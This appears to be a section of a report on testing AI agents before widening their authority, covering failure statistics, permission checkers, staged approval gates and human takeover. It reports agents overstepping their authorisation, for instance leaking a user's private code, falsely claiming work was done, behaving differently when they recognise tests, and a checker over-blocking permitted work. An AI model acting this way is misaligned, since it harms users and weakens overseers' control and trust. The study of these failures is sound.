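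Average losses are a reasonable guide when a company can absorb many failures, but not when a single failure could ruin it or kill someone. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves safety out of its overall reliability score and treats it as a separate, hard limit, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still have a good average. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests more repeat runs where mistakes have greater consequences, and recommends setting the minimum acceptable results before testing starts.

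### Failures too rare to test for

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same formula to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo's cars had driven roughly 275 million miles by June 2026, though their software kept changing.

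Those 275 million miles would show only that the death rate is below a limit. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, and Kalra and Paddock found that a few million miles could be enough to test for them.

Aircraft software has to meet a stricter standard. A common requirement, discussed in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure. Littlewood and Strigini show that if an observer starts with no knowledge of a program and watches it run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is 50%. A 50%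 chance of a billion trouble-free hours would therefore require a billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 114,000 years.

Finding and repairing faults during testing isn't enough to ensure high reliability. The faults that occur most often tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves the program less. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error about once in 5,000 years of running time. A repair can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one.

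### What earlier knowledge can add

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian methods express that knowledge as a probability, called the prior, and update it with the test results. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) finds that these methods can reduce the required test mileage to a feasible level when assessors already have fairly high confidence in a driverless car.

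The number of clean runs needed depends heavily on details of the prior that perhaps nobody knows. Suppose an engineer is 80% confident that an agent is safe and wants to be 95% confident. If a safe agent never takes a destructive action and an unsafe one does so once in 10,000 runs, about 15,600 clean runs are enough. But if a safe agent takes a destructive action once in 20,000 runs, the engineer needs about 31,200 clean runs, starting from the same 80% confidence, because the records of safe and unsafe agents are more alike.

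Conservative Bayesian inference addresses this by having assessors state only the part of the prior they can defend, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000". The result is then calculated under the least favourable assumptions that fit that statement. This avoids inventing detail in the prior, but assessors must still justify the 80%. Littlewood and Strigini show that to claim a typical life of a million hours after a thousand hours of testing, someone must more or less have believed in the million hours before testing began.

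A developer's past successes are only modest evidence that its next agent is safe. If ten earlier agents all proved safe, and the developer started with no other knowledge, the chance that the next one is safe is 11 in 12, or about 92%. Facts about the design can be much stronger evidence. An agent without a password for the live database is unlikely to be able to delete it, even if the agent has completed few runs. But developers need to check such facts, since Anthropic was wrongly confident that its cybersecurity tests had no internet access.

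### Runs that fail together

The rule of three applies only to independent runs, and an agent's runs are often far from independent. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave AI models 507 business tasks, such as processing refunds and updating insurance claims. Each model attempted every task 20 times in a simulated company that reset after each attempt.

| Model | Success rate on a single run | Tasks completed on all 20 runs |
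|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |

If runs were independent, the chance of 20 successes in 20 runs would be the single-run success rate raised to the 20th power, or about 0.03% for Claude Opus 5. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) gives this formula but notes that real runs often depart from it. Claude Opus 5 actually succeeded in all 20 runs on nearly half the tasks, so its success must depend mostly on the task.

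This helps managers decide what to delegate. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average, but a manager could hand over far more tasks to GPT-6 Astra and expect consistent results. It also means that repeating a task adds less evidence than trying a new one. Suppose a test runs 300 tasks 100 times each. If the task fully determines the outcome, 30,000 clean runs amount to 300 independent trials and can't support a claim that the failure rate is lower than one in 100.

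Most of the failures in this experiment came from tool errors that the models did not recover from. About 2% of Claude Opus 5's failures, or roughly one run in 150, were mainly a wrong change to the company's records. That is far more often than one in 10,000, although many such changes would be easy to correct.

Copies of an agent also share their mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that ten copies of one model, asked to forecast events, were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and that ten forecasters from different model families would be worth only about 2.2 by the same calculation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same company or are larger. A company that uses a second model to approve the first one's actions therefore can't multiply their failure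 rates to estimate how often both will fail, since a case that misleads one may well mislead the other.

Shared errors can also make failures arrive in clusters, which a long clean record doesn't rule out. At 1,000 runs a day, independent failures at a rate of one in 10,000 would occur about once every ten days, and staff could deal with each in turn. With shared errors, the same average rate could mean months without trouble, then dozens of failures in an afternoon when an unusual invoice format or a malicious message reaches every copy of the agent.

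On a long task, what counts as a run depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a dangerous task with four stages, where an agent has failed all ten trials of each stage. They count each try at one stage as an attempt. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the record supports the conclusion that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the record supports the same limit for only ten attempts. An agent that finds a password and saves it in its notes has kept some progress, so tests that start it afresh each time could greatly understate the risk.

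### After an update

A company that updates its agent monthly and discards the old record each time would need 1,000 clean runs a day to reach 30,000 before the next update. Keeping the whole record would be easier but assumes that the update changed nothing important. Boeing similarly relied on an old safety assessment after it expanded MCAS.

Companies may not know that a model has changed. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that the same test of the same named version of GPT-4o gave opposite results in May and June 2026. It attributes the difference to an unannounced update, but that is an inference from one case with eight runs a month. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a database function passed all its tests with Claude Sonnet 4, then failed one the next day. Ordinary randomness could explain the failure,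 but whatever the cause, passing every test one day was weak evidence that the function would pass them all the next.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent whenever its model version changes, until it passes validation again. *RADE* (2026) suggests a less disruptive check, in which a company replays a fixed set of past cases through the new version and measures how often the type of outcome changes:

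D = probability that the old and new versions choose different outcomes for the same case

The outcomes might be to pay, refuse or ask a person. By the rule of three, if 3,000 independent past cases produce no change, D is below about one in 1,000 for cases like those. The measure would miss an agent that still pays but now pays the wrong amount, so *RADE* pairs it with a correctness check and adds a fresh set of cases. These are proposals, and neither has a published record of preventing failures in use.

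When an agent receives a small update, replay can justify carrying over part of its old record. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes statistical methods for doing this, but they rely on assumptions, such as the assumption that the update was an improvement. If an update fixes one behaviour and damages another, that assumption is false and the old record overstates the agent's safety.

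### New tasks and chosen inputs

An agent's failure rate also depends on the task. In Li and colleagues' business experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 68.6% of retail runs but only 8.3% of car insurance runs. A company that promoted it from refunds to claims because of its retail record would have made a serious mistake. Smaller changes can also cause failures. Summer Yue's email agent worked on a small test inbox but lost her instructions in a larger one.

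Rare cases within familiar work cause a similar problem. If an agent has made 30,000 clean payments but only 300 were above £5,000, those 300 suggest only that its error rate on larger payments is no higher than about one in 100. The company should count the larger payments separately before it raises the payment limit.

Attackers choose their messages rather than sending a random sample. If one wording in a million makes an agent pay a fraudster, random testing will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, also proves that a clean test puts no limit on the harm from an attacker who waits until testing ends. Clean runs against skilled testers who try to break the agent are more informative, but they do not give a failure rate for real attackers.

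### Models that recognise a test

Unlike an aircraft part, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell records of tests from records of real use. It scored each model by how often it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among each company's models, the newest scored highest. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models and found signals inside all of them that distinguish tests from real use.

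A model may recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites an experiment in which only five of 25 models had compliance rates that differed by more than 1% between apparent testing and apparent use. It also cites evidence that models' written remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. These findings are reassuring for common behaviour, but a 1% difference is 100 times larger than a failure rate of one in 10,000. A model could easily appear consistent in such an experiment and still behave differently often enough to invalidate a record of 30,000 clean test runs.

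The error can go in either direction. A model might behave better because it suspects a test, or worse because it thinks its actions have no real consequences. Anthropic's models wrote that they thought this while they were attacking real systems. Developers can check for written signs of suspicion, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model mentions being tested in safety tests and in real use, but notes that a model may suspect a test without saying so. More realistic tests help, and the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) uses records of the institute's own coding agents as a comparison. It adds that some high-stakes tasks may look like tests however realistic the setting, because nobody yet gives models such tasks in real life.

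### Replay, parallel trials and shadow running

A developer can run thousands of copies of an agent at once and reset the simulated company after each trial. If a run takes ten minutes and 1,000 copies work in parallel, 30,000 runs take five hours. Nobody can test missiles or airliners this way. Agents can therefore quickly build some records that would take a car fleet years, at least for failures that a simulation can reproduce.

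The quality of the simulation then becomes the main constraint. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini observe that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, but that doubts about the test equipment and the pass-or-fail judgement now matter more. If an automated judge misses a fifth of destructive actions, n clean runs support an upper limit of 3.75/n on the rate of such actions instead of 3/n, which is a tolerable increase. But if the judge always misses one kind of damage, no number of clean runs can limit how often that damage occurs.

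Agents can also leave a detailed log of what they did, but a log is useful only if it is complete and someone checks the results. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) examined 45 real coding-agent sessions. Of the items agents marked as done after editing code, 57.8% had no test or other check between the edit and the claim. Counting those items as successes would inflate the agents' record. A viewer that kept only a fixed amount of recent history would also have lost 48.1% of the data. The paper's prototype log links each entry to the one before, so that later tampering is detectable, and takes up a fifth as much space as the original records.

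Replaying old cases shows how a new agent would handle problems that an earlier one failed to solve. Australia's government had this kind of evidence before Robodebt began, from a manual check of debts calculated by averaging income. A replay becomes less reliable once the new agent does something the old one didn't, because the log doesn't record how a customer or computer system would have responded.

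In shadow running, a system makes decisions that staff record and compare with a person's decisions but do not carry out. The invoice agent could process every real invoice for three months while a clerk makes the actual payments. The agent would then face the real mix of work, including current fraud attempts, and have fewer clues that it is in a test. Developers of driverless cars similarly work out what a car would have done if a test driver had not taken over. The method works best for single decisions, such as whether to pay a bill. In a long task, the agent never sees the results of its own actions, so the mistakes it would make later may not appear. The clerk can also be wrong, so someone has to investigate disagreements and check a sample of the cases where both agreed.

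### Which authority a clean record supports

A few hundred varied, error-free runs are reasonable evidence for letting an agent take low-stakes, reversible actions alone, such as labelling emails or sorting invoices. Errors in these tasks do little harm, and each one helps to measure the failure rate. Before letting an agent make small payments to existing suppliers, a company might want tens of thousands of recent runs with the current version, including shadow runs in which the agent processes real invoices without paying them. It might also want a limit on total spending. That record would support the same kind of payment at the same limit, but larger payments or foreign suppliers would need their own evidence.

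For actions that are irreversible and very damaging, a company usually can't gather a sufficient record, even with parallel trials, because the simulation would have to be accurate about extremely rare events. The company can reduce the possible damage, keep requiring a person's approval, or look for evidence other than failure counts. High scores on difficult tasks do not substitute for this record. One popular measure is the length of the tasks an AI system can complete half the time, based on how long those tasks take people. Zhu and Cai (2026) point out in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that this is not the time an agent can safely work unattended.

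Authority can still grow as evidence accumulates. "Confidence bootstrapping", a method for driverless cars, starts with a small deployment to limit early harm, then uses each trouble-free period to justify a larger deployment. Each increase in an agent's authority should be small enough that the company could tolerate the failures the agent's record has not ruled out. After 3,000 payments without an error, the company should be able to tolerate one error in every 1,000.

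## What else should be shown before an AI agent's authority grows?

In an October 2026 experiment, AI agents overstepped their authority in 19.2% of runs, and they still completed the task in about nine in ten of those runs. A company that counted only failed tasks would have recorded those completed runs as successes. Before expanding an agent's authority, a company also needs evidence that the agent stays within its permissions, that someone can undo its actions, that a monitor can stop it, and that its supervisors have the skill and time to supervise it. Someone independent should also have reviewed the proposed increase.

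### Agents that finish the job and overstep

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built the experiment in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* from 44 documented cases of an agent going beyond its instructions. The researchers, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina, turned each case into a test task and made 242 more by varying those tasks. For every task, they listed in advance the actions that would count as a breach, whether or not they caused harm. In one task, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult an online forum. The agent posts the user's private code in a forum reply, then reports the correct fix.

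The researchers ran every task with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3. They tried each model at low and high reasoning effort, in three software frameworks that connect models to tools, totaling 6,864 runs. They deliberately left the forbidden actions technically possible. Another AI model judged the results. A person checked 100 runs and agreed with that model's judgment about breaches in 97 of them.

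| Runs compared | Share with a breach |
|---|---|
| All runs | 19.2% |
| Low / high reasoning effort | 19.3% / 19.1% |
| Breach would cause direct harm / would not | 17.9% / 20.8% |
| Planted malicious instruction / ordinary pressure | 17.6% / 23.5% |
| Agent asked the user before finishing / did not | 14.0% / 21.6% |

An agent's ability to do a task was a poor guide to whether it would stay within its authority. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 each completed about 95% of their tasks. In the same framework at high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 10.5% of runs and GLM 5.3 in 26.6%. Testing only for attacks would miss many breaches, because ordinary pressures led to more of them than malicious instructions did.

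The tasks came from situations in which agents had already gone wrong, so the 19.2% is not an estimate for everyday work. The figure also leaves out any breach that was not on the list. But users report the same behaviour outside laboratories. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified 498 reports of agents going beyond the task and 276 of agents taking consequential steps without asking, compared with 81 of agents asking unnecessarily.

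Zhang and colleagues found that agents that asked first had a lower breach rate, even after adjusting for model, framework, effort and field of work. This is an association, and the researchers did not test a remedy. Agents may ask more often in tasks where the limits are easier to see. The simulated user also refused every forbidden proposal, and real people are less reliable.

### Permission rules and the monitors that apply them

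In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did test a remedy on a different set of tasks. They studied the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. Each has an automatic mode in which a second AI model, the permission checker, approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. The 128 main tasks were routine jobs such as restarting services and deleting old files.

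The checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond the agent's permission. They also blocked between 10% and 37% of permitted actions, so the data gave no good evidence that they could tell permitted actions from forbidden ones. Most of the errors happened because the checkers had not been shown the relevant rule. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor anything the agent's tools had returned. For example, a user asked an agent to delete old experiment files but did not say to delete only the user's own. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approved.

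When the researchers added the missing rules and reran the checkers on the same actions, the approval rate for those 132 actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. The checkers also blocked fewer permitted actions. The agents then repeated all the tasks with the rules included and proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs.

This is encouraging, but the researchers wrote the rules from the benchmark's answer key, and few managers could anticipate every relevant limit so exactly. Even if the 384 runs were independent, they would only support the claim that breaches occur in fewer than about one in 128 runs on tasks like these. Written rules also need enforcement, as Jason Lemkin found with Replit's agent.

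A company can test its own monitor by feeding it both forbidden and permitted actions. It needs both because a monitor that blocks too much can look like a great improvement when tested only on forbidden actions. When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's checker with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, the new checker let through one of 24 forbidden actions, down from ten. But it had refused all 197 requests that reached its second stage of checking, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

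### Undoing, stopping and supervising

A company can also test whether an agent's actions can be undone. PocketOS had backups, but its agent's deletion removed those too. Staff can let an agent act on a copy of the live system, then undo its work and time how long that takes. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a guide produced with the consultancy Capgemini, recommends that engineers test pausing an agent, revoking its access and reversing its work before the agent goes live. Staff also have to notice an error while it can still be reversed. If a system keeps deleted records for two days and staff check them weekly, most wrongful deletions will be permanent before anyone looks.

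Supervisors need testing as well. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked only 59.6% of these seven, and took about eight seconds over each decision.

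Some of the unrequested actions were fairly harmless, and nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Participants still approved about a third of the other unrequested actions. They were supervising a simulation with no money of their own at stake, so trained staff might do better. A company can test this by mixing known errors into its reviewers' work. The World Economic Forum suggests regular exercises of this kind, along with rotating the people who approve actions and focusing them on consequential ones.

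Independent review is still uncommon. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) cites an index of 30 deployed agents, of which 25 had no published internal safety evaluation and 23 had no third-party testing. Unpublished tests may exist, but customers cannot rely on them. Reviewers also have to examine the new authority itself, because an expansion can go unnoticed if an earlier version has already been approved, as happened with MCAS on the 737 MAX.

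### Proposals for deciding how much authority to give

ExxonMobil's separate ratings for capability and permission, described by Zheng and colleagues, use two five-level scales:

| Level | Capability: what the system can do | Permission: what it may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Return a result when called | Carry out single tasks when a person calls it |
| 2 | Reason well enough to help with decisions | Advise, while people act |
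| 3 | Plan and use tools to finish a defined task | Carry out multi-step work under supervision |
| 4 | Plan and finish open-ended work from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, without approval of each step |
| 5 | Run and adapt a whole operation | Decide alone within policies set beforehand |

A system's permission level cannot exceed its capability level. Reviewers choose a lower permission level if the risk is unacceptable, and if even level one is too risky, the system needs a redesign. They rate the whole system rather than its parts, because several level-three agents working together may amount to level four. ExxonMobil has applied the scales to two working systems, but nobody has compared the results with those of similar systems governed differently. The method also leaves the hardest question, whether the risk is acceptable, to the company's existing risk assessment.

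Arora and colleagues propose a written delegation policy that sorts actions into those an agent may take on its own, those it may only propose, and those it may never take. In their example, an agent that prepares hospital patients for discharge may read charts and compare medication lists on its own. It drafts discharge instructions for a clinician to approve, and it may never sign a discharge order. The policy also covers what the agent may remember, when it must stop, and which tests it must pass again after a model upgrade.

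Before writing the policy, the team must justify using an agent at all and commit to a measurable benefit, such as cutting discharge delays by 20% over 90 patients. Two experienced practitioners helped shape the proposal, but it has not been tried in a hospital or anywhere else.

Severity matters more directly in Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*. On their account, an agent may act alone only if it has probably met four conditions: it has the right task, relies on acceptable evidence, uses a permitted method and has the authority to act. In simplified notation, the rule for an action a is:

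P(all four conditions hold for a) ≥ α(R(a))

R(a) is the severity of the action, and α is the required confidence, which never falls as severity rises but is otherwise unspecified. One way to set α is to compare what a correct action saves, B, with what a wrong one costs, L. Acting alone breaks even when the probability of being right is L/(L + B). If acting alone saves £2 of staff time, an action that would cost £20 if wrong needs 91% confidence, and one that would cost £500 needs 99.6%.

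The formula depends on the agent reporting its confidence accurately. If an agent reports 99% confidence in decisions that are right 90% of the time, a high threshold will still let many errors through. Armesto and Kolb's conceptual framework is untested. They also usefully warn that steps acceptable on their own can be forbidden in combination, as when the same person drafts and approves a payment.

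For coding agents, Khan and K S attach particular evidence to each level:

| Level | What the agent may do | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Suggest code | None |
| 1 | Edit files with a person's approval | A record of which edits succeeded, and a report of unchecked work |
| 2 | Edit and hand back work without approval of each step | A check behind every claim of completion, or a flag that there was none; no leaked passwords |
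| 3 | Run several agents that build on each other's work | A trace of exactly which file versions passed between them; checks behind at least 95% of completion claims |
| 4 | Merge and release code within a set policy | Signed records of origin, independent tests of the result, a log that can be replayed, and automatic demotion if results worsen |

These gates are the most specific of the four proposals, and they would be hard to meet. In the coding sessions that Khan and K S studied, fewer than half of the comparable completion claims had a check behind them. The sessions all came from one developer, and nobody has tested whether the gates prevent failures. The prototype records only that a check ran, so it would count a failed test as evidence of success. The levels also don't depend on what the code does, so releasing a change to a payment system and correcting a spelling mistake on a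 web page could both fall under level four.

A company could combine these proposals because they address different questions. It might use ExxonMobil's scales to set an upper limit, a written policy to define which actions fall within it, and a severity threshold for individual decisions. It would still need a list of evidence, like Khan and K S's, to decide when to move up a level. The World Economic Forum's guide combines several of these elements in one authorisation record for each agent, with named people who must sign every expansion. The guide is based on workshops and interviews and reports no trial either.

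### A gate set by time

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor. Helping build the next model is a large increase in authority, because errors could carry over into a system that many people will use. Amodei wants legislation to require the wait, along with risk assessments and outside testing.

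A fixed wait is easy for an inspector to verify, and it does not require agreement on which test a model should pass. It also gives outsiders time to catch up, including political institutions, which Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared to a slow-moving tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

But time alone doesn't show that a system is safe. Knight Capital's faulty installation went several days without incident before live orders reached it. A 90-day wait is useful if independent testers have access to the model throughout and can extend the wait when they find a problem. Otherwise, it delays safe and unsafe models equally. The wait has been proposed but is not law, and no company has published results from one.

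### A refund agent in four stages

Suppose an online shop wants an agent to handle customer refunds. The shop could expand the agent's authority in four stages. The amounts in this example are invented.

| What the agent may do | Evidence required first | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a decision, while a clerk issues the refund | A written refund policy; sound decisions on past requests; a check that the agent cannot reach the payment system | Head of customer service |
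| Issue a refund after a clerk approves it | Tests of whether it keeps to the policy; clerks who catch planted errors and have time to look for them | Head of customer service and finance manager |
| Pay refunds up to £30 alone, with a limit of £1,500 a day | A sufficient record of correct proposals at this size; successful tests of the monitor and the off-switch | Finance manager, after a review by internal audit |
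| Pay refunds up to £300 alone, with a limit of £15,000 a day | A separate record for larger refunds; attempts by skilled testers to defraud it; a working way to cancel payments | Finance director, with a veto for an outside reviewer |

At the drafting stage, the agent's disagreements with past decisions can reveal gaps in the policy. For example, the policy may promise refunds for damaged goods but not mention customers who have already received a replacement. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that filling such gaps could prevent many later errors. A mistake at this stage does little harm, so one manager can reasonably make the decision.

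Before the agent issues refunds with approval, the shop needs to know whether the agent will refuse a customer who doesn't qualify but keeps pressing. *ScopeBench* (2026) uses similar tasks, which an agent can complete only by breaking its limits, so any agent that completes one has overstepped. If an agent fails, someone has to read the record of what it tried to see whether it kept to its limits or was just unable to break them.

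The shop also has to check that its clerks have enough time to review requests properly before approving them. Suppose 600 requests arrive each day and two clerks can each spend two hours on them. That leaves 24 seconds per request. If a proper check of the order history takes two minutes, the clerks can approve only 120 requests a day, so the shop should either limit the agent to that number or give the clerks more time.

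The approval stage produces much of the evidence for letting the agent pay refunds alone, provided the shop counts the agent's wrong proposals even when a clerk catches them. Without the clerk, those refunds would have gone through. The shop should also recheck a sample of approved refunds, because clerks will miss some errors. The number of correct proposals needed depends on how much a mistake would cost and how varied the requests are. The shop also needs a limit per customer, or someone could claim £300 in ten instalments of £30.

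The last increase multiplies both the largest single refund and the daily limit by ten, even though the work looks the same. If the shop reconciles its accounts once a week, the most it could lose before noticing rises from £10,500 to £105,000. Larger refunds also attract more determined fraudsters, so a good record on £20 claims is weak evidence that the agent can handle larger ones. The shop could hold each larger refund for 24 hours, but someone would then have to check the held refunds every day.

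The finance director should not decide this alone if cutting refund costs is one of the director's targets. An outside reviewer with a veto has less reason to overlook a weak result, although one who depends on the shop for future work is not fully independent. If the evidence falls short, the agent can keep paying small refunds indefinitely. The shop should also write down beforehand what would move the agent back a stage.

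### When gates become paperwork

Organisations are good at producing documents that satisfy a rule without making anything safer, as Knight did when it certified its controls. Yan's experiment gives more direct evidence about written permission rules. Before a simulated day, one group of participants wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions referred to them. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of unrequested actions, fewer than participants who had no rules and decided on each action individually. The group with rules felt no less in control than the group without them.

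One response is to require demonstrations instead of descriptions. For example, a team might have to stop a running agent in front of a reviewer, or its clerks might have to catch planted errors. A team cannot pass these tests by filling in a form. But demonstrations can also become routine as staff learn what planted errors look like, and a team that designs its own test may choose an easy one.

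Another response is to ask for less evidence where less can go wrong. Arora and colleagues would require only basic limits for low-risk tools, and would reject an agent where simpler software is good enough. This reduces the work, but it also gives teams a reason to classify their agents as low-risk. These gates certainly take staff time, but nobody has yet compared companies that use them with similar companies that do not, so the size of the benefit is still a matter of judgement.

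### When competitors skip the gates

A company that tests carefully may lose customers to one that does not. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, made this argument about an earlier call by Anthropic for a pause, telling Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown and that Elon Musk, for one, would never slow down. Although supporting a slowdown is easier than carrying one out, Musk later backed a September call by Amodei for one, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

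For ordinary business agents, the disadvantage may be smaller than it looks. Many tests can run in parallel within days, and some of the work makes agents more useful. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, adding explicit rules cut the share of permitted actions that the checkers wrongly blocked from 10–42% to 2–3%. A competitor that skipped this step would have an agent that was less safe and interrupted more legitimate work. Other gates, such as paying clerks to check refunds properly or hiring an outside reviewer, add costs without making the agent more useful.

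Companies that skip gates also risk an expensive failure, but this deters them less than one might expect. If a shortcut causes a disaster at one company in 50, the other 49 gain from it, and their rivals see far more successes than failures. Outsiders may also bear part of the damage, as they did when Anthropic's models reached other organisations' systems.

A law that applies to every company removes much of the advantage of skipping a waiting period, which is a good argument for making Amodei's compulsory. European trading firms, for instance, do not lose business to one another by having a kill switch, because all of them must have one. But a national law does not bind foreign developers, and a leading company may support a rule partly because it slows the others. The case for a legal requirement is strongest where a failure would mostly hurt people outside the company, since a company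 that bears its own losses, such as a shop that issues bad refunds, already has a reason to be careful.

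## Can people take over when automation is withdrawn?

When a company takes authority away from an AI agent, it hands work back to people, some of whom may not have done it for months. Experience from cockpits and cars suggests that many will struggle unless they have kept in practice. On 1 June 2009, the autopilot on Air France flight 447 switched off, probably because ice crystals had blocked the speed sensors. Two co-pilots suddenly had to fly the airliner by hand at 35,000 feet, at night, over the Atlantic. They lost control within a minute, and less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 228 people aboard.

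### Why automation makes the remaining work harder

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the problem in industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Operators therefore keep the hardest work but rarely get to practise it.

Physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a novice. Operators usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. They also need to know what the plant has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for the process, but someone responding to an alarm can't do that.

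Monitoring does little to keep people ready to take over. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if little happened on it. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them.

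A shortage of people who can take over from an automated system may take years to appear, because the system's first supervisors often used to do the job themselves. If a company's clerks paid invoices for ten years before an agent took over, they probably make good reviewers, but the company may have trouble replacing them when they leave.

### Four minutes over the Atlantic

The final report on flight 447 (2012), by the BEA, France's air accident investigator, gives the sequence:

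| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The pilot flying takes the controls and soon raises the nose |
| 0:11 | The other co-pilot says they have lost the speed readings |
| 0:31 | The speed on the left-hand display becomes correct again |
| 0:46 | A continuous stall warning begins, and the pilot flying keeps raising the nose |
| 1:37 | The captain returns from a rest break, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
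| 4:23 | The recording ends |

In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, and the pilot must lower the nose to recover. Neither co-pilot mentioned the stall warning or identified the stall. The warning was also misleading. The aircraft's computers rejected the angle reading whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so the warning stopped while the stall was severe. When the pilot flying lowered the nose, the speed readings became valid and the warning came back, which could have made the right action look like a mistake.

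The original fault lasted at most about a minute. The crew could probably have waited it out by following the procedure for unreliable speed readings, which is to hold a suitable pitch and engine power. Neither co-pilot called for that procedure. They had nearly 9,500 flying hours between them. Each had practised the procedure in a simulator, but neither had trained in it, or in manual flying, at high altitude.

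The BEA cites other causes besides lost skill. The crew got no clear message that the speed readings disagreed, and the co-pilots worked together poorly once they were confused. Crews in earlier incidents had also failed to apply the procedure. More broadly, the investigators criticized the safety model for expecting pilots to steady the aircraft first and then diagnose the fault. On flight 447, the crew's initial loss of control made the fault harder to diagnose, so both safeguards failed together.

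### Which skills pilots lose

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines in a simulator with different parts of the automation removed. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, mostly in aircraft with computers that handle the navigation.

Pilots in one experiment still flew fairly well by hand. During arrivals, without the autopilot or the display that shows pilots how to steer, they strayed off course in one of 48 assignments. They missed 10% of assigned altitudes by hand and 2% on autopilot, but the experiment was too small to establish a difference.

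The pilots did much worse when navigating without the flight computer. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon a landing approach, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one completed the exercise without a significant error. None of the 16 practised this kind of navigation in their normal work.

The researchers also disabled the system that announces instrument faults, then introduced three faults:

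| Fault | Pilots who noticed a problem | Pilots who diagnosed it | What happened to the flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 16 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Heading was wrong | 15 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
| All speed readings were wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 triggered the stall warning |

Noticing a problem therefore didn't ensure a safe response. In the speed test, which resembled the failure on flight 447, half the pilots triggered the stall warning at least four times. But 14 of the 16 lowered the nose at the first warning, unlike the pilot flying on flight 447.

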